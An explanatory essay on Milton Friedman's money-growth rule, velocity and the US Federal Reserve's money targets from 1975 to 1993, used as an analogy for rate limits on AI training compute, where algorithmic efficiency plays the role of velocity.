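# Money-growth rules and rate limits on AI compute

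## Friedman's rule, velocity and effective compute

A money-growth rule commits a central bank to letting a chosen measure of money grow at a fixed yearly rate, whatever the economy is doing. Milton Friedman, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the idea famous from the late 1950s, and economists call his version the k-percent rule, where k is the fixed rate. In the 1970s, several central banks facing high inflation adopted yearly money-growth targets close to his proposal. Most later abandoned them because the link between the money they were counting and the spending they wanted to restrain had shifted.

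Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence have the same form as a money-growth rule. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. A rate limit on training compute would cap how fast that number may grow from year to year, rather than its size, to slow the growth in what AI systems can do. As with money, the relation between the limited quantity and the one people care about changes over time, since researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute. In each case a short identity describes the relation.

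### The equation of exchange

For money the identity is the equation of exchange:

M × V = P × Y

M is the stock of money, P the price level and Y real output. PY is nominal GDP, total spending on output at current prices. V is velocity, the number of times a year that each unit of money is spent on output. Since V is defined as PY divided by M, the equation MV = PY always holds. *Velocity and the Demand for Money* describes velocity as the reciprocal of the fraction of annual income that people hold as money. If they hold thirteen weeks' income, velocity is 4 a year. If they hold twenty-six weeks' income, velocity falls to 2, and the same stock of money corresponds to half as much spending.

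In growth rates the products become sums:

money growth + velocity growth = inflation + growth of real output

The right-hand side is the growth of nominal GDP. If money grows by 6% and velocity by 1%, nominal GDP grows by about 7%. If real output grows by 3%, prices then rise by about 4%.

None of this predicts anything without a claim about how velocity behaves. In a 1952 paper, Friedman described the quantity theory of money as the view that velocity behaves in a stable or coherent way, as Lothian and Tavlas (2016) recount in *How Friedman and Schwartz Became Monetarists*. He contrasted it with the Keynesian theory, in which the stable relation is between income and consumption. But in 1943, while working at the US Treasury, he had plotted the growth of money against the growth of income for 1899 to 1929 and called the relation "extremely unstable". Nelson (2009), in *Milton Friedman and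 U.K. Economic Policy*, considers that verdict untenable, because the points in Friedman's chart show a clearly positive and fairly tight relation. The same data could therefore be read as showing a loose relation or a close one, depending on the standard the reader applied.

M can be defined in several ways. A central bank directly controls only the monetary base, which consists of currency and the reserves that commercial banks keep with it. Commercial banks create most of the rest of the money stock as deposits. A monetary aggregate is a defined total of some or all of this money. M1 is roughly cash and checking deposits, and M2 adds savings and some time deposits. HET Website's *Monetarist Economic Policy* relates the base to the money stock as M = mH, where H is the base and m is a multiplier that depends partly on banks' balance-sheet choices. A central bank that wants to influence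 inflation through money therefore works along a chain from the base to an aggregate, then to nominal GDP, and then to prices.

The aggregate in the middle of that chain is an intermediate target, a measurable quantity that a policymaker controls because he expects it to move with the real goal. The central bank can reach it sooner and more directly than it can reach inflation, but the method depends on velocity. After a lasting change, or drift, in the relation between the limited quantity and the real goal, the central bank meets its target but misses that goal, as happened in the United States in the 1980s.

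### Friedman's case against discretion

Friedman came to favour a fixed rate of money growth through his research on the Great Depression. In 1948 he still favoured a rule under which the money stock would rise by the amount of any government deficit and fall by the amount of any surplus, and banks would have to hold reserves equal to 100% of their deposits. That year he began the research with Anna Schwartz that became *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963). Lothian and Tavlas trace his change of mind through drafts and letters. By 1956 he and Schwartz had monthly figures showing that the American money stock fell by 35.9% between June 1929 and March 1933. The next largest fall in the five severe contractions since 1879 was 5.5%. They also found that money growth had peaked 14 or 19 months before the economy did, depending on how they dated the peak. By 1958 Friedman believed that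 the Federal Reserve had started the Depression and deepened it.

Friedman also objected to discretionary policy because he doubted that a central bank could time it well. Bordo and Schwartz (1983) explain in *The Importance of Stable Money* that, to smooth the business cycle, a central bank's action has to take effect when the disturbance does and be of the right size. Officials take time to recognise a disturbance and respond (the inside lag), and the change in money growth takes more time to affect activity (the outside lag). Friedman held that both lags were long and, worse, variable. Over 18 peacetime cycles since 1870, he and Schwartz found that, on average, money growth peaked 16 months before business did and reached its trough 12 months before business did. These averages are of little help to an official deciding whether to act now if the next lag may be much shorter or longer.

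In *A Program for Monetary Stability*, a 1962 lecture with the same title as his 1960 book, Friedman (1965) gave a then-recent example of the delay in monetary policy's effects. The Federal Reserve tightened early in 1959, when an expansion was barely six months old. By his account, the effect arrived a year to eighteen months later and helped end the expansion in 1960. A money-growth rule that did not respond to the cycle would avoid such late responses.

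Friedman also distrusted the arrangement that gave officials this power. In a 1951 letter to Clark Warburton, an economist at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, he wrote that a wise central banker must be ready to do the opposite of what everyone else is doing, "hardly the way to win friends and influence people". He thought competent officials would be hard to find and would face political pressure once in office. He was milder about individuals in the 1962 lecture, where he said that the ablest and most public-spirited men might have made the mistakes of 1929 to 1933, and that a system in which a few people could make mistakes of that size was a bad one. He therefore wanted the rule set in legislation.

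Bordo and Schwartz, who favour the rule, report mixed evidence on whether it would have done better than actual policy. In Friedman's 1960 comparison, the rule did better between the wars, but the postwar result was unclear. Most studies of the period up to the mid-1960s found that discretion had beaten steady money growth of 3 or 4%. A later simulation for nine industrial countries, covering the late 1960s to the late 1970s, favoured the rule. The weakness of all such exercises is that the analyst has to assume how velocity would have behaved under a policy that nobody followed.

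Hetzel's *Contributions of Milton Friedman to Economics* quotes the general objection that Walter Heller, who had chaired President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, made in a debate with Friedman: "let's not lock the steering gear into place", given the twists in the road ahead. Friedman denied that steady money growth locked anyone in, in Heller's sense. He argued that economists did not know enough to do much better and that a steady rate would prevent the worst errors, but he never claimed the rule was the best conceivable policy.

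### Where 3 to 5% came from

Friedman first proposed the rule, with money growing 4% a year, in an unpublished lecture at Wabash College in June 1956. He guessed that it would have worked better than the Federal Reserve's actual policy in perhaps 90% of months. In 1958 he told the Joint Economic Committee of Congress that price stability required money growth of 3 to 5% a year. *A Program for Monetary Stability* (1960) made that range part of a full plan for reform.

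The growth-rate form of the equation of exchange shows where numbers of this size come from. Set inflation to zero and rearrange:

money growth = growth of real output − growth of velocity

American output had grown by about 3% a year over the long run. HET Website takes velocity growth to be zero, or nearly so, and gets money growth of 3%. That is only the bottom of Friedman's range, because it makes little or no allowance for falling velocity. In *The Demand for Money*, Friedman had observed that in countries where real income per head rises over the generations, the money stock generally grows at a decidedly higher rate than money income. Velocity therefore trends downward as people grow richer and hold more money relative to their income. If it falls by about 1% a year, money growth becomes 3 − (−1) = 4%, the middle of the range. In the 1962 lecture he expressed the rule as one third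 of 1% a month, which compounds to slightly more than 4% a year.

Any such figure depends on how money is defined. Friedman and Schwartz counted currency held by the public plus the demand and time deposits of commercial banks, and they chose that total because it had moved closely with income. A different aggregate would have had a different trend in velocity and so a different k.

Warburton did the same calculation before Friedman and stated his allowance for velocity explicitly. In the 1940s and 1950s he recommended money growth of 5% a year, of which 1.5 points offset a steady decline in velocity that he expected to continue. In the 1950s velocity began to rise. Warburton assumed that the new trend would last and lowered his figure to 3%. If he kept the same estimate of output growth, 3.5%, the lower figure implies velocity growth of about half a point a year. If Congress had written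 his original 5% into law, the rule would have produced inflation of about 2% a year under the new trend, even if the central bank had complied perfectly.

### Simons and the price level

Henry Simons, who taught Friedman at Chicago, disliked discretion as much as Friedman did but preferred a different rule, a law requiring the monetary authority to keep a price index stable. In *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy* (1936), he argued that the weakness of a fixed quantity of money is the danger of sharp changes in velocity. When frightened people hoard cash, each dollar changes hands less often, so spending falls even if the money stock follows its rule exactly. An authority required to hold the price level stable would have to offset the fall in velocity, whatever its cause. Consistent with this concern, Simons blamed the Depression on a collapse of confidence after the stock market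 crash of October 1929, followed by a rush from bank deposits into cash that drained the banks' reserves.

Friedman's argument for a money rule, in a 1967 essay on Simons, was largely historical. He wrote that a few facts about 1929 to 1933 that Simons could not have known "made all the difference". New figures on the money stock had persuaded Friedman that the central bank's conduct was the main source of the disaster, and a money rule was meant to constrain that conduct.

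Friedman also had a technical objection to targeting prices. Hetzel (2017), in *What Remains of Milton Friedman's Monetarism?*, quotes his view from the 1960 book that the link between money and prices over short periods was "too loose and too imperfectly known" to make the price level an objective. Friedman later put the lag from money to inflation at about two years, so a central bank that responded to current prices would be reacting to conditions long past. An instruction to stabilise prices would not tell officials what to do this month or which price index to use, so it would give them back the discretion that the rule was meant to remove.

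The economist David Glasner, in Uneasy Money's *Milton Friedman's Dumb Rule*, thinks this argument fails on its own terms. Friedman wanted a rule for something that the central bank controls directly, but private banks issue most of the deposits in any aggregate he considered. On that view the money stock is a target, just as the price level is. Glasner adds that 100% reserves would not have solved this, because depositors could have moved their funds into accounts that the requirement did not cover. He is right about the definitions, and Friedman conceded that holding the growth rate steady would involve technical difficulties and some deviations. Friedman can still argue that the central bank controls the money stock more closely than the price level, but the money stock is also further from what the public wants from the central bank. Simons chose the price level, which is closer to that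 goal, and accepted that officials would need judgement to hit that target.

### Effective compute

The choice between a quantity that is easy to control and one that matters returns with AI. The identity is:

E = A × C

C is training compute. A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods have reduced the compute needed to reach a given performance since a base year in which A equals 1. E is effective compute. Suppose a developer needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some test score in the base year, and two years later better methods cut this to a quarter. A is then 4, and a new run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, so it should perform about as well as a run four times its size using the old methods.

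Growth in A and C is so fast that percentages become awkward, and researchers count in orders of magnitude (OOM) instead. One OOM is a factor of ten, and a factor of x is the base-10 logarithm of x in OOM. In these units the growth rates add exactly:

growth of E = growth of A + growth of C

If compute quadruples in a year (0.60 OOM) and algorithmic efficiency triples (0.48 OOM), effective compute grows twelvefold (1.08 OOM). Adding the percentage increases, 300% and 200%, would give only a sixfold rise. For money the difference hardly matters. If the money supply grows by 4% and velocity falls by 1%, nominal spending grows by 2.96%, compared with 3% from simple addition.

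A limit on C alone leaves A free. Take a ceiling of 0.2 OOM a year on training compute, which permits growth of 58%, and suppose for illustration that algorithmic efficiency improves by 0.5 OOM in the same year. Effective compute then grows by 0.7 OOM, or fivefold. To hold the growth of E at a chosen rate, a regulator would have to set

growth of C = chosen growth of E − growth of A

which is Friedman's formula with the letters changed. The sign of the correction differs, however. Friedman's velocity was drifting down, so the allowance for it raised the permissible growth of money. Algorithmic efficiency rises, and every gain in it lowers the growth of compute that is compatible with the same growth of E. The correction may also be far larger than Friedman's single percentage point, although estimates of it vary.

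The two identities also differ in what people can observe. Statisticians measure nominal GDP and the money stock separately, then divide to get velocity. Nobody measures effective compute separately, so researchers have to estimate A, typically by comparing how much compute older and newer methods need to reach the same performance, and multiply it by physical compute. The result can depend on which performance they choose.

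### Why limit a rate

A growth rule is the natural kind of rule for money because the size of the money stock matters little in itself. In the thought experiment from which Friedman liked to start, doubling the stock eventually doubles the price level. The damage comes from changes in the stock, especially when people did not expect them and have signed contracts and taken on debts based on other assumptions.

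That reasoning does not transfer to AI, where levels matter. Slower growth would delay a model that can find and exploit a flaw in a power grid's software, but would not prevent it. The argument for limiting the rate rests instead on ignorance and time. A ceiling on the size of training runs requires someone to name the number of FLOP at which danger begins, and better algorithms would lower that number every year. A rate limit avoids the need for that number by keeping each generation of models a modest step ahead of the last, which people have had a chance to test and use. It also gives evaluators, companies and legislators longer to act between generations. A regulator who cannot say where the danger begins may still be able to say how fast developers should approach it, which resembles Friedman's modesty about what economists knew.

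A rate limit delays growth in training compute. Under a ceiling of 0.2 OOM a year, a thousandfold increase takes at least fifteen years, compared with three years at 1 OOM a year. The twelve extra years are valuable if people use them to make the systems safer, but have little value otherwise. Someone who is confident that a particular scale of training is too dangerous has reason to prefer a limit on the amount of training compute, or to want both limits.

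The AI chain also has a second link that the identity leaves out, from effective compute to dangerous capability, meaning an ability of a model that could cause serious harm. For money, the step from nominal GDP to inflation is still arithmetic, because inflation is the growth of nominal GDP minus the growth of real output, which usually changes slowly. Dangerous capability can't be calculated from effective compute in this way. Log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of text it has not seen, tends to fall smoothly as effective compute grows. But a regulator can't tell from a lower error alone whether the model can now help a novice make a pathogen. The regulator could therefore keep the growth of E exactly on course and still be surprised by what a model can do.

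The table pairs the terms of the two identities. This pairing is a hypothesis to be tested, and the paired terms in any row may turn out to behave differently.

| Role in the chain | Money | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity under the limit | Money stock (M) | Training compute (C) |
| Link that can drift | Velocity (V) | Algorithmic efficiency (A) |
| Quantity that the limit should steer | Nominal GDP (PY) | Effective compute (E) |
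| Harm to be avoided | Inflation | Dangerous capability |

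## Money targets in the United States, 1975–1993

The Federal Reserve adopted money targets because Congress required it to. In 1968 a joint committee of the House and Senate recommended judging the Fed by whether the money supply grew by 2 to 6% a year. Friedman welcomed the idea, but the recommendation had no effect. The following year he offered to help the Fed's chairman, William McChesney Martin, design procedures for controlling money growth. Nelson (2007) recounts in *Milton Friedman and U.S. Monetary History* that Martin agreed the Fed could control it better but doubted that steadier growth was desirable. Inflation then rose, and consumer prices increased by 12% during 1974. In March 1975 Congress passed Concurrent Resolution 133, which obliged the Fed to announce numerical targets for money growth in advance and to report whether it had met them.

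The Fed set its own targets, the first of which was for M1 to grow by between 5 and 7.5% from March 1975 to March 1976. It also announced ranges for M2 and M3. These targets resembled Friedman's rule only loosely, because the range was wide and, until the end of 1978, the Fed began a new one-year range every quarter from wherever M1 then stood. If M1 grew at a yearly rate of 10% for one quarter, it would end the quarter about 0.9% above the path implied by the middle of the range, and the next target would start from that higher level. Economists call this base drift, and it makes each overshoot permanent. If this happened every quarter, M1 could grow by 10% a year under a target of 5 to 7.5%.

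Benjamin Friedman (no relation to Milton) and Kenneth Kuttner tested whether the targets influenced policy. In *A Price Target for U.S. Monetary Policy?* (1996), they estimated how the Fed moved the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, in response to inflation and unemployment. They then checked whether the rate also responded when M1 strayed from the middle of its target range. For the first two years or so, they found no sign that it did.

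### Missing money

The case for an M1 target depended on M1 velocity, which had risen by about 3% a year since the 1950s. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis built the best-known forecasting equation on that trend. In the equation, growth in gross national product (GNP), the measure of total spending then in use, depended mostly on M1 growth in the current quarter and over the previous year. Dewald (1988), in *Monetarism Is Dead; Long Live the Quantity Theory*, notes that spending in the equation also grew by about 3% a year independently of money. If M1 grew by 4%, the equation therefore forecast spending growth of about 7%.

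The St. Louis trend implied a much lower k for stable prices than Friedman's 3 to 5%, which applied to a broader definition of money. If output and velocity both grow by 3% a year, the formula from the previous section gives M1 growth of zero. Dewald's charts, which begin in 1907, show that M1 velocity rose steadily only from the 1950s to the 1970s and moved irregularly in every other period. The equation had therefore captured a trend peculiar to the years used to estimate it.

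The first problem appeared within a year of the first target, when people held much less money than a standard money-demand equation predicted. Such equations estimate how much money people want to hold, usually from income and interest rates. Goldfeld (1976), in *The Case of the Missing Money*, fitted one to American data from 1952 to 1973 and ran it forward for ten quarters, using its own earlier predictions as inputs so that errors could build up. By the second quarter of 1976 it predicted 9.8% more M1 than people held, a gap of nearly $30 billion. When he fitted the same equation to data ending in mid-1971 and ran it forward for the same length of time, it finished only 2.6% off.

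Goldfeld traced the problem to checking deposits, which his equation over-predicted by 14.3%, while his equation for currency worked reasonably well. High interest rates had given companies a strong reason to keep less cash in accounts that paid nothing, and better cash management made this possible. Goldfeld tried to measure this activity with bank debits, the value of cheques written on deposits, which rose from 5.4 times GNP in 1950 to 15.2 times in 1975. But companies that move money between accounts to hold less of it also write more cheques, so he warned that debits were partly a result of the change he wanted to explain.

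Missing money meant that velocity had risen faster than the equations implied. Enzler, Johnson and Paulus (1976), in *Some Problems of Money Demand*, noted that M1 had generally run on the low side of the Fed's targets. The Fed could have hit them by supplying banks with more reserves, but that would have meant even lower interest rates and higher incomes, making policy looser than anyone had intended, soon after double-digit inflation. In the 1980s velocity moved the other way, and the same kind of target would have made policy far too tight.

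### The change of October 1979

On 6 October 1979, with inflation at about 12%, the Fed under its new chairman, Paul Volcker, announced that it would control money more closely. Until then its trading desk had bought and sold securities to hold the federal funds rate near a chosen level. If people wanted more money at that rate, the desk supplied the reserves that banks needed, so M1 could grow past its target until the committee decided to raise the rate. Friedman had long criticised the Fed for raising the rate too slowly and too late.

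Under the new procedure, the Fed set a path for nonborrowed reserves, meaning reserves that banks had not borrowed from the Fed. Banks had to keep reserves in proportion to their deposits. If M1 grew too fast, they needed more reserves than the path supplied, and had to borrow from the Fed or bid for one another's spare reserves. This bidding pushed up the federal funds rate, which discouraged lending and slowed the growth of deposits. The rate could therefore rise without a vote. It averaged more than 17% in April 1980, fell to 9% in July during a short recession, and reached 19% in January 1981.

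Friedman and Kuttner's estimates confirm that M1 now influenced policy. Between October 1979 and September 1982, when M1 stood 1% above the middle of its range, the federal funds rate was 1.48 percentage points higher than inflation and unemployment alone would have implied. At other times the figure was 0.3 of a point, too small to distinguish from zero. So the Fed responded to the target for about three years, but it moved interest rates a great deal and did not deliver smooth money growth. Dewald calls the new procedures a cover for restrictive policy. He argues that the Fed needed very high interest rates to stop inflation, and that a money target allowed it to raise them without appearing to choose them. Newspapers reported that economists at the St. Louis Fed celebrated the October announcement, and Dewald thinks the celebration was premature.

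### New accounts and the retreat of 1982

For decades American law had barred banks from paying interest on checking deposits. A law passed in March 1980 allowed banks nationwide to offer negotiable order of withdrawal (NOW) accounts from the start of 1981. These worked like checking accounts but paid interest, at first up to 5.25%. To prepare for them, the Fed had already split M1 into two measures: M1-A, which contained currency and ordinary demand deposits, and M1-B, which added NOW accounts and similar deposits.

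Neither total could now be compared with its earlier values. When a household moved its checking balance into a NOW account, M1-A fell and M1-B stayed the same. If it moved savings there, M1-B rose even though the household had no plan to spend more. The Fed therefore published a third figure, shift-adjusted M1-B. Its staff used surveys and banking data to estimate the share of money in new NOW accounts that had come from savings, and subtracted it from M1-B.

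The estimated shift adjustment determined whether the Fed was meeting its target. The 1981 target range for shift-adjusted M1-B was 3.5 to 6%. M1-B grew by about 5% without the adjustment but by little more than 2% with it, so policy looked on course by the unadjusted figure and too tight by the adjusted one. The adjustment was sensible, but it made enforcement of the announced rule depend on a staff estimate. The same would be true of a compute limit that a regulator adjusted for algorithmic efficiency.

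In 1982 the Fed renamed M1-B as M1, dropped the adjustment and set a target range of 2.5 to 5.5% for its growth. The economy was in a deep recession, unemployment was approaching 11%, and Mexico announced in August that it could not service its foreign debts. M1 nonetheless grew well above the range because velocity was falling. At its October meeting the Fed's policy committee stopped using M1 to guide policy and returned to a procedure that kept the federal funds rate steadier. It expected large, temporary inflows into checking accounts as tax-exempt savings certificates matured, and it knew that Congress was about to let banks offer new types of accounts.

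In 1982, M1 grew by about 9% and its velocity fell by about 5%. If the Fed had held M1 growth within its target range of 2.5–5.5% and velocity had fallen just as much, nominal GDP would have changed by between −2.5% and +0.5%. It actually grew by about 4%, the weakest growth in two decades.

### Inflation fell and the link broke

The table shows M1 growth, the change in M1 velocity and inflation. The figures come from official statistics and are rounded to whole percentages. Changes in M1 and velocity are measured from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next, and changes in consumer prices from December to December.

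| Year | M1 growth | Change in M1 velocity | Consumer price inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 7 | +3 | 13 |
| 1980 | 7 | +2 | 13 |
| 1981 | 5 | +4 | 9 |
| 1982 | 9 | −5 | 4 |
| 1983 | 10 | +1 | 4 |
| 1984 | 6 | +4 | 4 |
| 1985 | 12 | −4 | 4 |
| 1986 | 15 | −9 | 1 |
| 1987 | 6 | +1 | 4 |

Inflation fell from 13% to 4% in two years. The Fed lowered it by bringing about very high interest rates and a severe recession while announcing money targets. M1 growth slowed only in 1981 and was higher in 1982 than in any of the previous three years, so the fall in inflation did not follow a step-by-step reduction in money growth. Advocates of targets can fairly claim that the targets gave the Fed political cover, but the fall in inflation doesn't prove that a fixed rate of M1 growth works, since the Fed never held M1 to one.

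The link between M1 and spending broke down in the 1980s. M1 grew faster between 1982 and 1986 than it had in the inflationary years before, yet inflation stayed at 4% or less. Von Furstenberg (1987), in *Stock/Flow Ratios with Money and Debts*, estimated that M1 velocity grew at an underlying rate of 3.3% a year from 1972 to 1981, then fell by 2.2% a year from 1982 to 1986. He measured velocity as spending divided by the M1 of two quarters earlier, to allow for the time money takes to act.

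### Why velocity fell

M1 velocity had risen for thirty years, partly because inflation pushed up interest rates. People and companies gave up more interest by keeping money in checking accounts, so they learned to manage with less. This incentive reversed in the early 1980s, when market interest rates fell and M1 began to pay interest.

Falling market interest rates made NOW accounts, interest-bearing checking accounts counted in M1, a more attractive place to keep savings. At the end of 1981, six-month commercial paper (short-term corporate debt) paid 12.9%, which was 7.65 percentage points more than a NOW account at 5.25%. By the end of 1986 the commercial paper rate was 5.7%, and at an unchanged NOW rate the gap would have been less than half a point. Many people then had little reason to move savings out of their checking accounts, so M1 came to include money they did not plan to spend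 soon. Banks could also offer accounts with no interest ceiling from January 1983, and regulators removed the last ceilings on NOW accounts in 1986.

Von Furstenberg's figures make it hard to blame the new accounts alone. The debt of American households, governments and nonfinancial businesses stayed close to 1.36 times GNP from 1972 to 1982, a ratio so steady that Benjamin Friedman had proposed it as a second target alongside money. The ratio then broke from its past pattern at about the same time as M1 velocity, and reached 1.80 by the end of 1986. If savers had merely moved deposits into checking accounts, M1 would have grown faster relative to debt, but debt outgrew M1 by more than 3% a year both before and after the break. There must have been a wider cause, and lower inflation and interest rates are an obvious candidate.

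Dewald reports similar evidence. He and William Gavin, an economist at the Cleveland Fed, forecast spending from M2 growth over each American business cycle since 1919, using only data from the previous three cycles. The errors had little consistent relation to changes in interest rates or real growth, but they moved with changes in trend inflation. When trend inflation fell by one percentage point, spending growth tended to come in about 0.4 of a point below the forecast. They found a similar pattern across 39 countries. This suggests that disinflation helped lower velocity by giving people a reason to hold more money, so the Fed could not have relied on the relation between M1 and spending even if it had pursued the target perfectly.

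### A strict 3% rule in 1986

If Congress had written a 3% growth rule for M1 into law, expecting velocity to keep growing by 3.3% a year, it would have expected nominal GDP to grow by about 6.3% a year. Under the new trend, with velocity falling by 2.2% a year, the same rule would have produced nominal GDP growth of 0.8%. Real output could grow by about 3% a year, so prices would have had to fall by roughly 2% a year or the economy would have had to run below capacity.

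The year 1986 was worse than the trend. Velocity fell by 9%, so the equation of exchange gives

1.03 × 0.91 = 0.94

Nominal GDP would have fallen by about 6%, but it grew by about 5%. For comparison, it fell by about 2% in 2009, during the worst recession since the 1930s.

This calculation overstates the damage, because velocity would not have fallen by 9% if the Fed had allowed M1 to grow by only 3%. Scarcer money would have raised interest rates, which would have encouraged people to economise on money again. In the formula that Milton Friedman used in 1983, a rise of one percentage point in the commercial paper rate raises velocity by about 0.84%. For nominal GDP to keep growing by 5% with M1 growing by 3%, velocity would have had to rise by 2%, which is 11 points more than it did. Interest rates would have needed to be about 13 percentage points higher, or near 19%. Much of the adjustment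 would therefore have come through lower spending. Velocity may have responded even less than the formula implies, since von Furstenberg could find no reliable effect of interest rates on velocity in the data for 1982 to 1986.

### Friedman's forecast

On 1 September 1983, Milton Friedman published an article in the *Wall Street Journal* titled "Why a Surge of Inflation is Likely Next Year". M1 had grown at an annual rate of 13.8% in the first half of the year, according to the figures then available. Friedman thought the damage was done and the Fed had no safe middle course. If it let money keep growing at that rate, the economy would overheat and inflation would rise, probably in the middle or latter part of 1984. If it slowed money growth sharply, it would cut the recovery short.

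Friedman based his forecast on a careful account of velocity, which von Furstenberg reconstructs. In that account, velocity rose by 3.1% a year, plus an extra 3 points over an expansion, and responded to interest rates as described above. Friedman chose the interest-rate coefficient so that the formula exactly matched the expansion of 1975 to 1981. He then tested the formula on the recession that followed, up to the end of 1982. It missed the change in velocity by only half a percentage point, but the test covered less than two years.

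The Fed slowed money growth. Over the year to the third quarter of 1984, M1 and real GNP each grew by 6%, and inflation stayed at 4%. Money growth then rose again and passed 15% in 1986, while inflation fell further. Friedman's formula predicted that velocity would rise by 11.4% over the first four years of the expansion, but it fell by 9.0%. The error was almost thirty times as large as the earlier one that had given him confidence in the formula. Dewald adds that Friedman forecast a recession in 1984 and inflation in 1986, and neither occurred.

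By December 1983, Friedman's explanation was that money growth had become so erratic that people felt less certain about the future and held more money as a precaution. Von Furstenberg replied that velocity should then have resumed its old growth once the instability stopped increasing, but it did not. To find out how soon an observer could have known that the pattern had changed, he applied a standard test for a break in a statistical relation to the data as they had accumulated, quarter by quarter. He concluded that the evidence was overwhelming by the end of 1982 at the latest, eight months before Friedman's article. The test uses figures as revised by 1987, so the warning would have been less clear at the time. Von Furstenberg admits in a footnote that he did no better himself, having warned in 1984 of a return of stagflation, the combination of high inflation and weak growth.

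### Whether money still predicted anything

A central bank can use a money measure even if velocity varies, as long as the measure improves its forecasts. Friedman and Kuttner tested whether M1 did so at 81 successive dates, from the end of 1974 to the end of 1994. At each date they used the previous fifteen to twenty years of data to forecast the next quarter's output growth and inflation from past output growth, past inflation and changes in the federal funds rate. They then checked whether adding the last four quarters of M1 growth improved the forecast by more than chance would explain.

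M1 never helped predict output, even by the loosest standard used. It helped predict inflation at every date up to early 1983 and at none afterwards. M2 never helped predict inflation, and it helped predict output only once, at the end of 1975. The result for M2 depends somewhat on the method. In another calculation, with a two-year horizon, M2 accounted for a noticeable share of the movements in output until about 1989.

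Friedman and Kuttner considered several reasons why money might have stopped predicting. They rejected the simplest, that M1 had become too steady for its effects to be visible, because M1 growth became much more variable after 1980. To compare the other explanations, they separated disturbances to spending, the supply of goods, the demand for money, and monetary policy itself. This required assumptions, for example that only supply disturbances change output permanently. On those assumptions, the variability of money-demand disturbances relative to spending disturbances nearly doubled between the decade ending in the early 1980s and the decade ending in the early 1990s. They concluded that new technology, deregulation and new kinds of deposit had made the public's demand for money unstable. They thought the Fed's use of the targets played a lesser part, which bears on Goodhart's law, that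 a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control.

The Fed stopped setting a target for M1 in 1987 and relied on M2, whose velocity had shown almost no trend since the 1950s. The relation between M2 and nominal GDP then failed as well. In 1992 M2 grew by about 2%, below the Fed's range of 2.5 to 6.5%, while nominal GDP grew by about 6%. Savers were moving money from low-paying bank deposits into bond and stock mutual funds, which M2 did not count, so M2 velocity rose by about 4%. If the Fed had pushed M2 growth up to the middle of its range, nominal GDP growth might have reached 8 or 9%. Dallas Fed economist John Duca found that each of three episodes of missing money coincided with banks losing ground to other financial firms. In 1993 Fed chairman Alan Greenspan told Congress that the Fed had downgraded M2. The Fed kept publishing ranges for money growth, which it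 avoided calling targets, until 2000.

Milton Friedman agreed with Greenspan's decision. In an interview quoted in the Mercatus Center's *What Would Milton Friedman Say about Market Monetarism?*, he said that rigid M2 targeting between 1992 and 1995 "would not have been a good thing to do", and that he did not know whether he would have had the sense to abandon it himself. When the economist John Taylor asked him about the change in velocity, in an interview published in 2001, he said, "I'm baffled".

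### The monetarist reply

Friedman's main defence was that the Fed had never tried his rule. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said the Fed had often talked about paying attention to money growth but had "almost never" done so, because its officials thought like bankers and cared about interest rates. The record supports him. M1 growth in the table ranges from 5% to 15%, and it swung widely within each year even from 1979 to 1982, when the Fed paid it the closest attention. Any failure in those years was that of a loose target range with a moving base, and later of a procedure for raising interest rates.

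His argument doesn't remove the difficulty with velocity. Steadier money growth might have brought inflation and interest rates down more gradually, and so made velocity fall more slowly. But Congress would still have allowed interest on checking accounts and the mutual fund industry would still have grown, so the trend of M1 velocity would probably still have changed. Someone would have had to notice the change and alter k, and Friedman's experience in 1983 shows how hard that would have been.

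Other monetarists argued that the Fed had counted money wrongly. M1 and M2 are simple sums, in which a dollar in cash and a dollar in a savings account count equally. William Barnett, then an economist on the Fed's staff, proposed in 1980 that statisticians weight each component by the service it provides as money. He named the resulting totals Divisia aggregates, after François Divisia, the French economist whose index formula he used. The weights come from the interest that people give up. If a safe investment that nobody can use for payment returns 15% and a savings account pays 5.25%, the holder of the account gives up 9.75 points for its convenience. Cash pays nothing, so its holder gives up all 15. The growth of the index is the sum of the growth rates of the components, each multiplied by its share of the total interest forgone:

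growth of Divisia money = s₁ × g₁ + s₂ × g₂ + …

Here g is the growth of a component and s is its share.

A Divisia index handles the shifts of 1981 without any survey. A household might have $100 in a savings account and $100 in a NOW account, both paying 5.25%. If it moves $10 from savings to the NOW account, M1 rises by 10% because it counts only the NOW account. In a Divisia index that covers both accounts, each has a share of one half, so the index changes by 0.5 × 10% − 0.5 × 10% = 0. A switch from cash into savings would lower the index, because savings provide less of the service that people want from money.

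Barnett had an early success in September 1983, the month of Friedman's warning, when he wrote in *Forbes* that his index showed no explosion in money, because much of the apparent surge came from the new kinds of account. In 1996 Michael Belongia, a former St. Louis Fed economist, repeated five published studies using Divisia measures instead of simple sums, and the main conclusion changed in four of them. So part of the instability that economists found in money came from measurement error. But the velocity of Divisia money also falls when interest rates fall, because people want to hold more of it. Barnett's results are therefore a good argument for watching Divisia money, but a weaker one for fixing its growth rate for decades.

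Another repair keeps the same measure of money but corrects for changes in its velocity. Mercatus Center's *What Would Milton Friedman Say about the Recent Surge in Money Growth?* describes a method by Michael Belongia and Peter Ireland, who adjust M2 growth for the trend in M2 velocity, estimated at each date from only the current and past data a central bank would have. Between 1990 and 2019, the correlation between real M2 growth and real output growth was −0.33 without the adjustment and +0.26 with it. The adjusted correlation is still much weaker than the link before 1990, and the estimated trend always lags behind the actual one.

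Friedman compared monetary policy to a thermostat in *The Fed's Thermostat* (The Wall Street Journal, 2003). A house with a good thermostat burns more fuel on cold days and less on warm ones, while the indoor temperature hardly changes. Someone who compared fuel use with indoor temperature would find no relation and might conclude that the furnace did nothing. Friedman thought the Fed had acquired such a thermostat around 1985. If it varied the money supply skillfully to offset changes in velocity, money would stop predicting spending even though the Fed was controlling spending through money. *Reflections on Monetary History* makes the same argument about central banks in several countries.

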